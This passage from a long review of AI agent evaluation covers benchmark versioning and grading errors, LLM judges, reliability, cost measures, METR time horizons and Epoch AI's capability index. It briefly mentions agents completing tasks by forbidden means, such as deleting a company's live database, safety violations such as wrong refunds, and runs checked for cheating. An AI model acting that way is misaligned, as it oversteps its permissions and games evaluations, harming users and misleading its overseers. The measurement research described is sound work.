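| A label showing whether the agent, customer or grader took each action | The reference solutions in the agents' records |
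| The version of the grader and task data beside each score | Retail scores from different success rules, and airline scores from different criteria |
| A list of results that changed after re-grading | The new order of agents in banking and the reversed results in airline |
| A limit on failed or mismatched calls, above which re-grading stops | The false drop in four telecom scores |

For saved runs that people have already downloaded, Liu also recommends including a list of known errors in the archive. People who copied the data earlier won't see a warning on a website, but they also won't get the list unless they download the archive again.

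Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose accompanying each result with a standard file that records the versions of the benchmark, grader and harness, the model's settings, the date, the cost and the number of failures of each type. The file would have shown which τ²-bench release produced a score. It would not have revealed HAL's ungraded runs, because its template has no category for runs that the grader skipped. If the harness counted costs twice, the file would contain the doubled cost.

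Some researchers and developers already report the grading version or separate results from different versions. In *Learning on the Job*, a study of memory for agents, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) state that they graded τ-bench's banking tasks with version 1.0.1, so readers can tell that their scores reflect the grading corrections. According to Liu, results from τ²-bench's release 2.0.0 appear on a separate leaderboard tab from older results, with a warning not to compare the two.

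*OSWorld 2.0* defines each release by fixed versions of its tasks, code, websites and machine images. Its developers publish corrections as a new release and leave the old one unchanged. Terminal-Bench publishes the scores of several agents on both version 2.0 and version 2.1. The largest improvement was 12.1 per cent, for the coding agent Claude Code with Opus 4.6. A reader who has only an old score can use such figures to estimate roughly how much the changes matter, but the effect differed between agents, so the same correction can't be applied to every score.

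Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should include an audit trail with the results of manual reviews, any requirements that are tested but not stated in the tasks, and checks for leaked answers. Ganhotra also argues that leaderboards should report a separate score for any part of a benchmark that is more reliable than the rest.

Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024 and stopped recommending in February 2026. OpenAI suggested SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July after finding that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. OpenAI did not publish which tasks it had judged broken, so other researchers can't simply remove them and recalculate the scores.

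Keeping to one version of a benchmark also preserves its known mistakes. Wang and colleagues used τ²-bench 0.2.0 even though release 1.0.0 had corrected some of its tasks. This keeps comparisons within their study consistent, but an agent can still lose credit for a correct action if the old reference solution is wrong. Reporting results on both the original and the corrected tasks, as Cuadron and colleagues did with τ-bench Verified, takes more work but lets readers compare a new agent with older ones without relying only on the faulty version.

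## Proposals for criteria that apply to any domain

Some researchers propose judging every agent by the same few criteria, whether it repairs software or books flights. The main candidates are the share of written subgoals an agent achieves, how reliably it behaves, and how much its work costs. However, someone still has to write the subgoals and rules for each task, so equal scores can represent very different amounts of work.

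### Subgoals written as plain sentences

Comparing databases, searching for strings and matching tool calls each require software built for the benchmark. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* replaces these checks with grading notes, which are short sentences such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A note can describe a tool call, the order of several calls, or something the agent should tell the user. An LLM judge reads the task, one note and the record of the run, then decides whether the agent satisfied the note. The judge needs no access to the environment, so the same prompt works for any benchmark once its reference solutions are rewritten as notes.

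For a task i with a set of notes G, the progress of a run τ is

progress = (1/|G|) Σ judge(i, g, τ)

The judge returns 1 for an achieved subgoal and 0 otherwise. It checks each note several times, and the majority verdict counts. An agent's run succeeds if its progress reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, the agent must achieve every subgoal, as in FlowBench.

The framework, called TED, also repeats each task and keeps the best result:

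MaxProgressRate@k = mean over tasks of the highest progress in k runs

Like pass@k, this measure can give inconsistent agents high scores. An agent that completes a task once and achieves nothing in 19 other attempts receives full credit for that task.

Two further measures take account of speed. If p(t) is the progress after t turns of conversation, then

AUC = ∫ p(t) dt, from the start to the maximum number of turns

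PPT = p(T) / T, where T is the number of turns the agent needed to reach its final progress

AUC, the area under the progress curve, is higher when progress comes early, while PPT, or progress per turn, doesn't depend on when it comes. In one task about finding a reminder, GPT-5 asked clarifying questions before using any tools, while Mistral Nemo used the tools first and asked afterwards. Both had a PPT of 0.20, but Mistral Nemo's AUC was 0.88 and GPT-5's was 0.61. Asking first may waste time in a search for a reminder, but it would be sensible before a bank transfer, so a higher AUC isn't better in every domain.

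PPT can also favour an agent that completes less of the task. If the shop agent reaches 75 per cent in three turns but leaves the wrong postcode in place, its PPT is 0.25. An agent that gets everything right in five turns has a PPT of only 0.20.

### The same agents in a different order

The researchers tried TED on 21 airline and 25 retail tasks from τ²-bench, with 20 runs each. They also used 37 scenarios from ToolSandbox, a test of assistants that handle messages, contacts and reminders, with eight runs each. GPT-4.1 was the judge and played two versions of the user, an expert who gives complete information and a non-expert who leaves things out.

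On the easier airline tasks, the original τ²-bench method and TED give these results:

| Model | Original method, pass^4 | TED mean progress, expert user | TED mean progress, non-expert user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

Mistral Nemo comes last under the original method and second with TED's expert user. With the non-expert user it is last again, and the order matches the original except that the top two models swap places. The simulated user therefore seems to affect the ranking more here than the switch from a database check to judged subgoals. The figures also measure different things, since pass^4 requires four complete successes and mean progress gives partial credit. The easy set appears to contain only about five tasks,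 so a single task can change a model's score considerably.

Rewriting a benchmark as subgoals can also drop some of its criteria. ToolSandbox defines milestones (events that must happen) and minefields (events that must not), but TED uses only the milestones. An agent that reached every milestone but also did something forbidden would lose credit under ToolSandbox's score but not under TED's.

### How far to trust the judge

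The researchers checked the judge by comparing its verdicts with a person's on eight samples of 27 to 42 subgoals each. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. These figures are somewhat inflated because any subgoal the person marked as "ambiguous" counted as agreement. The judge also can't detect a silent failure. If the shop's software reported a new address but never saved it, the record of the run would look like a success.

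Other studies that ask a judge about specific criteria report similar agreement. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), the judge and a person agreed on 96 per cent of 941 decisions, and two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the person. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.93 for AgencyBench.

However, an LLM judge can grade consistently and still disagree with a benchmark's own scoring. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that an LLM judge's repeated grades on τ²-bench matched each other 98.2 per cent of the time but matched the benchmark's native database check only 56.2 per cent of the time. A coin toss would match a pass-or-fail grade half the time.

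The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the judge or the native grader was wrong. τ²-bench inherited faulty reference solutions from τ-bench. AgentRewardBench, an earlier study, compared evaluators with expert labels on 1,302 web-agent runs and found that rule-based graders under-reported success. A judge can therefore be right when it contradicts a native grader, but measuring how often requires independent human labels.

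Written criteria make judges more consistent with each other. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, the rank correlation between different judges was 0.35 when they rated answers on a few abstract qualities. It rose to 0.82 when they used a checklist fixed before grading. The study did not test whether the judges agreed with human experts, so they may have shared some mistakes.

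Judges also differ in how lenient they are. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 runs. Of the 56 runs that the people had failed, Claude Sonnet passed 2 and another judge passed 10. Both judges had substantial agreement with the people overall, but an agent would tend to get a higher success rate from the second.

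*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out transactions, recommends using a judge's measured error rates to correct its results. The method comes from medical testing:

true success rate = (judged rate − a) / (b − a)

Here a is the share of failed runs that the judge wrongly passes, and b is the share of successful runs that it rightly passes. Suppose two judges each report a success rate of 60 per cent and each rightly pass 90 per cent of successful runs. If the first wrongly passes 4 per cent of failed runs and the second 18 per cent, the corrected success rates are 65 and 58 per cent respectively. The correction requires human labels for the kind of task being judged, since a judge that is strict on refund tasks may be lenient on slide tasks.

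### Judges that can inspect the environment

A judge with tools can open a file or query a database to check what happened, whereas a judge that reads only the transcript has to rely on it. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind τ-Knowledge) measures how much tools help. It has 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs from web search, file and database work, and office software. For the last two areas, the benchmark replays each run so that the judge can examine the final state.

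They scored judges by F1, treating the runs that really succeeded as the ones a judge should approve.

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Tools added about 13 points for both models tested with them. GPT-5 mini gained most in office software, including 31 points for PowerPoint, where a transcript of clicks contains little information about the finished slide. Still, Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored higher than GPT-5 mini with them, so a stronger model can make up for missing access. More turns of inspection raised scores, but more reasoning did not always help. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high.

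These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that approved every run would score about 67 on the file and database tasks. Each of those tasks has up to three successful and three failed runs, so roughly half the runs are successes, and approving everything would find all of them with a precision of about 50 per cent. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 67.5 on the file tasks and 67.3 on the database tasks, and DeepSeek scored just under 73 on both. For this kind of work, a script that checks the final state is safer wherever someone can write one. Some of the labels are also uncertain, because those for part of the search tasks come from a vote among six language models, including versions of two that were also tested as judges.

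Better judges can't make up for evidence missing from a run's records. In a test reported in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, people read the logs of 96 runs and rated progress from 0 to 10 without knowing the official results. They gave the passing runs an average of 8.86 and the failing runs 7.88. Much of the difference between success and failure was evidently in the final files, which the logs did not fully show.

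### Writing the criteria automatically

Subgoals are hard to use everywhere because someone has to write them for every task. A single list of questions for all tasks would avoid that work, but seems less informative. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit* compared a checklist written for each task with five fixed questions. Given one run that passed the official test and one that failed, the task-specific checklist scored the passing run higher about 69 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for the fixed questions. (Ties count as half, and guessing would give 50 per cent.) The two methods did not score exactly the same runs, so the gap is approximate.

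In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can write the whole evaluation, including the metrics and code, rather than only judge a run against existing criteria. They gave coding assistants the source code and run records of 20 agents, including a trip planner and a medical document processor. Without special guidance, the assistants wrote more than 12 metrics per agent, many of them measuring speed or token counts. Some assistants planned careful criteria but then wrote code that only counted keywords.

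EvalAgent, a system with built-in instructions and templates for evaluation, raised the share of evaluations that ran at the first attempt and produced meaningful results from 17.5 to 65 per cent. The rest crashed or produced meaningless results, such as the same score for every run.

Zhou and colleagues used another AI system to compare the evaluations in pairs. It chose the same overall winner as at least two of three human experts in 39 of 40 cases. However, the experts usually preferred EvalAgent, so always choosing EvalAgent would also have matched them in most cases. The AI matched the experts only half the time when judging which evaluation plan was better. A developer could reasonably use a system like EvalAgent to draft an evaluation, but should check what each metric computes.

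### Reliability

Reliability is a natural shared criterion, because users in any field want to know whether an agent will behave consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures.

| Dimension | Question | What they measure |
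|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Results, choice and order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Accuracy of the confidence it states after each task |
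| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks with violations, and their severity |

For consistency of results, let p be the share of runs of a task that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

C_out = mean over tasks of 1 − 4p(1 − p) = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent that handles the shop task correctly in six of eight runs has p = 0.75 and a consistency of 0.25. An agent that always fails has a consistency of 1, as would the do-nothing agent from τ-bench. The measure is deliberately separate from ability, so it is useful only alongside a success rate. It also depends on the number of runs. With the five runs that Rabanser and colleagues used, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

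Robustness compares the success rate under changed conditions with the original one:

R = min(changed success rate / original success rate, 1)

A fall from 80 to 60 per cent and a fall from 40 to 30 per cent both give 0.75. The do-nothing agent would again score 1, since it ignores the instructions however they are worded.

For predictability, the agent states a confidence c between 0 and 1 after each task. With y = 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

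P = 1 − mean of (c − y)²

This formula, based on the Brier score from weather forecasting, measures calibration and discrimination together. Calibration means that the agent succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination means that it is more confident about its successes than about its failures. An agent that states 80 per cent confidence for every task and succeeds on 80 per cent of them has a P of 0.84. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not indicate which results to check.

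P also depends on ability, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that always states its true overall success rate has a P of 0.75 if that rate is 50 per cent and 0.95 if it is 95 per cent. An improvement in predictability can therefore come partly from an improvement in accuracy.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score, 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the average because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1 per cent could otherwise look acceptable.

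### Slower gains than in accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks, in which a general assistant searches the web and works with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors. They ran each task five times and also tested five rewordings of it. In a separate test, tools failed with a probability of 20 per cent.

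Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but several did noticeably worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and it got worse for some of the newest models. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to attempt a task.

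Accuracy and reliability are different scales, so comparing how fast they improved needs some care. Most models already scored close to 1 for handling faults and changed formats, so two of the three parts of robustness had little room to rise. The separate results are stronger evidence than the combined trend, and they show that repeated runs of the same task still often end differently. The study used one harness per benchmark, and another harness might produce different results.

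An imperfect agent's reliability needs to be measured separately from its success rate. An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to use than one whose failures vary, because a company can keep it away from those tasks. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent needs no separate measurement, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent and can safely be confident.

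These measures use the same formulas everywhere, but they still don't transfer easily between benchmarks. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page, the same agent's reliability varies substantially with the type of task, and a score from a single benchmark can mislead. The scores also depend on each benchmark's own grader. When a faulty answer key marks a correct result as wrong, an agent that was right to be confident looks overconfident. Nearly all the agents had better predictability scores on the cleaned τ-bench tasks than on the full set.

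### Cost and effort

Developers who can spend more can raise accuracy more easily, for example by running an agent several times and choosing among the results. *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor and others at Princeton, argued that focusing only on accuracy had produced needlessly complex and expensive agents. It also argued that this focus had misled researchers about where gains came from, because a new design might win only by calling the model more often. The paper proposed reporting cost and accuracy together and designing agents to do well on both. Two years later, Yehudai and colleagues still list the lack of standard cost measures among the main gaps in agent evaluation. They suggest tracking token use, fees, running time and overall resource use.

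These quantities are not interchangeable. In an invented comparison, two agents complete the same task:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 30 | 10 |
| Tokens | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Cost | $0.30 | $1.00 |
| Time | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

Agent A uses three times as many steps and tokens, but it is cheaper and faster because it runs on a small, quick model. Either agent could be called "more efficient", depending on which row is used to compare them.

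Token use doesn't rise in proportion to steps either, because an agent usually rereads the whole conversation at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads a total of 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and 210,000 over 20. Providers often charge less for text the model has recently read and more for text it writes, so two runs with equal token counts can cost different amounts.

Each measure also has a weakness when used to compare results over time or between companies. A provider can cut its prices, which changes the dollar cost of an old result even though the agent is the same. Token counts are hard to compare because models divide text into tokens differently. Time depends on how busy the servers are, and each harness has its own definition of a "step". Publishing the numbers of tokens read, reread and written lets others recalculate the cost at current prices, provided the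 log is correct, but HAL's double counting shows that it can be wrong.

Dividing performance by effort gives a single figure but hides the performance itself, which users may care about most. Li and colleagues' AgencyBench divides the average score by the number of attempts and, separately, by the number of tokens. On the second measure, an agent that scores 30 per cent with a million tokens is twice as efficient as one that scores 60 per cent with four million. A user who needs the task done may still prefer the second agent. A chart of accuracy against cost shows both, so readers can rule out any agent that is less accurate and more expensive than another.

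Users also need to know how much the cost varies. Rabanser and colleagues calculate each resource's standard deviation across runs, divide it by the mean, average these ratios, and take

C_res = exp(−average ratio)

The ratios have no units, so the formula can combine dollars, seconds and tool calls. If each typically varies by half its mean, the score is about 0.61. The score measures how predictable an agent's resource use is, so an agent that always costs $100 per task would score 1.

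### Equal percentages and unequal work

Written subgoals let benchmarks use the same form of question, but the subgoals remain unequal. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit* provides unusually direct evidence of this because it applied the same rules and the same checklist-writing model to three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Checklist items | Items per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench (tasks with written procedures) | 87 | 713 | 8.2 |
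| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 585 | 6.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 336 | 3.4 |

Passing one more item adds about 12 percentage points to the score on a typical SkillsBench task and about 30 on a typical SWE-bench task. A score of about 70 per cent could mean meeting seven small requirements out of ten on one benchmark and two large ones out of three on another.

The common procedure doesn't make the scores equally informative across benchmarks either. On Terminal-Bench, the passing run scored higher than the failing run of the same task in 40 of 69 pairs, lower in two, and the same in 27. On SWE-bench, 58 of 74 pairs were tied, and the judge found too little evidence in the logs to decide 42.1 per cent of the items. In one pair, both runs met all three requirements from the problem report, and only the official software tests showed that one had failed.

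*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores how an agent works instead of counting subgoals. It uses the same four criteria in eight domains, from law and finance to travel: whether each turn serves the goal, avoids waste, uses the available information and checks its results. Applying them to 320 tasks required 12,541 task-specific descriptions of good and bad behaviour, about 39 per task. "Checks its results" could mean recalculating a total in a finance task and testing a repaired server in another. Four judges gave fairly similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.81, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the detailed descriptions.

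### Rules that belong to one domain

Some requirements depend on the rules of a particular job. A judge needs the airline's policy to tell whether an airline agent was right to refuse a refund. Yehudai and colleagues note that benchmarks rarely test whether agents follow rules on data privacy and access. They call for measures that penalise an agent for completing a task by forbidden means, such as deleting a company's live database.

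Rabanser and colleagues use one formula for safety but wrote separate rules for each benchmark. On GAIA, giving a person's phone number is correct if the question asks for it. On τ-bench, an agent may tell customers their own details but must not reveal another customer's. The τ-bench rules also forbid opening an account based on a name alone, or refunding more than the customer paid. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and a judge could not calculate the right amount from a general instruction to "behave safely".

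A benchmark can report shared measures alongside its own. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit* scores the log alone, then gives a second score that counts the official result as one more checklist item. A run that meets all nine items but fails the official test drops from 100 to 90 per cent. This stops a failed run from getting full marks, but the penalty depends on the length of the checklist. With three items, the same failure reduces the score to 75 per cent. Reporting the official result in its own column avoids this problem.

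Wu and colleagues score the result and the process separately, and count a run as a pass only if both scores are high enough. The process requirement rejected 21.2 per cent of the runs that would have passed on the result alone. The two scores have a correlation of 0.47, so neither can replace the other. The rejected runs may not all have been "lucky", the term Wu and colleagues use, because a judge may also mark down an unusual but sound approach.

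Their score for the result shows how much can depend on a domain rule inside a common formula:

task score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery from errors)

Safety is 0 if the agent commits a severe violation and 1 otherwise. In the shop example, completion is 75 per cent, and with full marks for recovery the run scores 80 per cent overall. If the shop's rules treat sending a parcel to the wrong address as a severe violation, the same run scores 0.

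## Attempts to place results from different benchmarks on one scale

Two methods put agents' results on a common scale without changing each benchmark's own metric. One converts success rates into the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. The other estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, then gives every model a single ability score. Both are better at ranking models than at measuring the gaps between them, and neither removes the effects of the success rule or the harness.

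### From human time to a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The agent is usually several times faster than a skilled person on the tasks it completes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version of the method, Time Horizon 1.1, which begins by timing people on tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour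 and another four hours has a length of two hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. About four people had typically attempted each task. METR had no valid human time for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, the agent attempts every task several times, and each run passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

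p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which p is 1/2), and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks.

Suppose an agent passes 80 per cent of tasks that take people 30 minutes and 20 per cent of tasks that take them eight hours. Two hours is halfway between these two lengths on a logarithmic scale, because it is four times 30 minutes and a quarter of eight hours. The curve through both results has h = 2 hours and β = 1.

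The same curve gives the 80 per cent horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β) = 2 hours × 1/4 = 30 minutes

With a β of 0.5, the 50 per cent horizon would still be two hours, but the 80 per cent horizon would be only 7.5 minutes.

Two numbers determine the whole curve, so results at one end affect the other. METR (2026) notes that an agent that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80 per cent horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. Similarly, when METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

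Time horizons can separate agents that have the same native score. An agent that passes half the tasks on a benchmark of ten-minute jobs has a horizon of about ten minutes, while one that passes half the tasks on a benchmark of three-hour jobs has a horizon of about three hours. But the conversion starts from passes and failures, so it still depends on each benchmark's success rule. Suppose a clerk would need four minutes for the online shop example. The run with the wrong postcode would fail under τ-bench's rule, lowering the agent's horizon, but pass under AgencyBench's, raising it.

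### Current estimates and their uncertainty

GPT-4 has a time horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5 about two hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies figures from METR's data file as of October 2026, lists 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). The estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, is about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the test being nearly saturated and doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The test has few very long tasks, and the figures for how long those tasks take humans are more often guesses.

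In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so it would be hard to tell from the data whether a model that passes nearly all of them has a horizon of 20 hours or 200. By October, METR had logged no further updates to the page. Its next report on model capabilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

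METR also tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same runs. Most of them reduced the estimates for recent models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes), usually within 5 to 10% for other models |
| No human time above eight hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models |
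| Correction for errors in human times | Perhaps 25 to 40% lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |

The lower result for private tasks shows how much a few tasks can matter. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, including five research problems on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects the small number of tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

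The growth rate of the time horizons is more stable than the horizons themselves, partly because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the rate unchanged. When METR (2026) moved to version 1.1, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the human times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

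Researchers disagree more about the 80 per cent horizons. METR's alternative curves raise them by up to 100 per cent for recent models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Because the proposed corrections go in opposite directions, the 80 per cent figures are a weak basis for deciding how much work to give an agent without supervision.

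### Whether human time measures difficulty

A time horizon is a useful common scale only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and comparing it with how long the task takes people. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of time with a flexible curve.

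To check the fit, they divided the 79 groups of similar tasks into five parts and predicted the results in each part from the other four. Their two models had better average scores than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from language models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The time humans took on a task predicted its difficulty well over the whole range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks longer than those in the current test could include another range where difficulty hardly rises with human time, or one where it rises steeply, and the straight-line method would not reveal it.

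Tasks of equal length also vary widely in difficulty for agents. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing any particular two-hour task.

The time a task takes humans is less closely related to model success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and another study that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model's 12-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore little help in predicting the length of the customer-service cases it could handle.

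Even within software, the tasks have clearer instructions than most jobs and are graded automatically. The people METR timed had no prior knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who knew the code might need much less time. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, performance dropped substantially, so a stricter success rule would shorten the horizons.

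### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Statistical linking uses item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, and doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans. These methods estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test questions together, but as separate quantities. Examiners can therefore compare students who took different tests, as long as the tests share some questions or some students took both.

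Epoch AI applies this idea to whole benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is steep if a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

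In an invented example of this linking, models A and B have scores on two benchmarks, while C has a score only on the first and D only on the second.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| D | Not tested | 50% | 2 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so benchmark 1 can have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Reversing the formula gives

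log(score / (1 − score)) = α_b (C_m − D_b)

For benchmark 1, the left side is about 1 for model A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and these are their abilities. On benchmark 2, it is −2 for A and 0 for B:

−2 = α_2 (1 − D_2)

0 = α_2 (2 − D_2)

The solution is D_2 = 2 and α_2 = 2. Benchmark 2 is harder and separates models more sharply. Models C and D both scored 50 per cent, but D is two units more able.

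Epoch AI has many models and benchmarks, and no set of abilities fits every score exactly, so the software looks for the best overall fit. A benchmark with a strict success rule, such as τ-bench, gets a higher difficulty, so it could contribute to the same scale as a benchmark that gives partial credit.

The formula requires every score on a benchmark to follow the same rules. Retail scores from τ²-bench's releases 0.2.0 and 1.0.0, for example, should count as results from two benchmarks. It also assumes that a very weak model scores close to 0. A do-nothing agent gets 38 per cent on τ-bench's airline tasks, which breaks this assumption unless someone adjusts the scores first.

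### What a unit of ability means

The index's scale is a convention. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later 150, because it had changed the scale. The change is harmless by itself, like converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but neither score can be used to claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another.

*General capability* raises a more serious objection, that even the gaps between models depend on the choice of curve. With the usual curve, a rise in score from 27 to 50 per cent is one unit of ability, and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent is two. Other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well but would give different gaps. A good fit therefore can't show that equal intervals on the index are equal gains in ability.

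The index also assumes that the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape once shifted and stretched. Without this assumption, the data can determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. The models' ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with the index, so a chart of the ranks alone would look much like a chart of the index.

The choice of benchmarks can also distort trends in the index. Developers usually design new benchmarks to separate the best current models. If progress slowed and new benchmarks became sensitive to smaller differences, the index could still show steady improvement. The fitted slopes can correct for this only if the curves have the assumed shape.

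Time horizons and ability scores can make the same results look very different. METR's chart shows time horizons growing exponentially in hours, while Epoch AI's index rises closer to a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, nearly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. Each unit of ability then multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, so steady growth in ability appears as exponential growth in hours.

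Treating hours as a direct measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.5's horizon was 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6's was about seven hours longer. If hours measured capability directly, AI would have progressed more in the two and a half months between these models than in its whole earlier history.

### Whether benchmarks rank models alike

Placing all models on one scale assumes that a single ability explains most of their results. *General capability* reports that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, much as people's results on different intelligence tests do. But this pattern can still have large exceptions, especially between agent benchmarks and older tests.

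*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared results on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, with results on SWE-bench Verified. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 per cent differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench. Scores on tests of mathematics and short programming problems also correlated weakly with SWE-bench scores.

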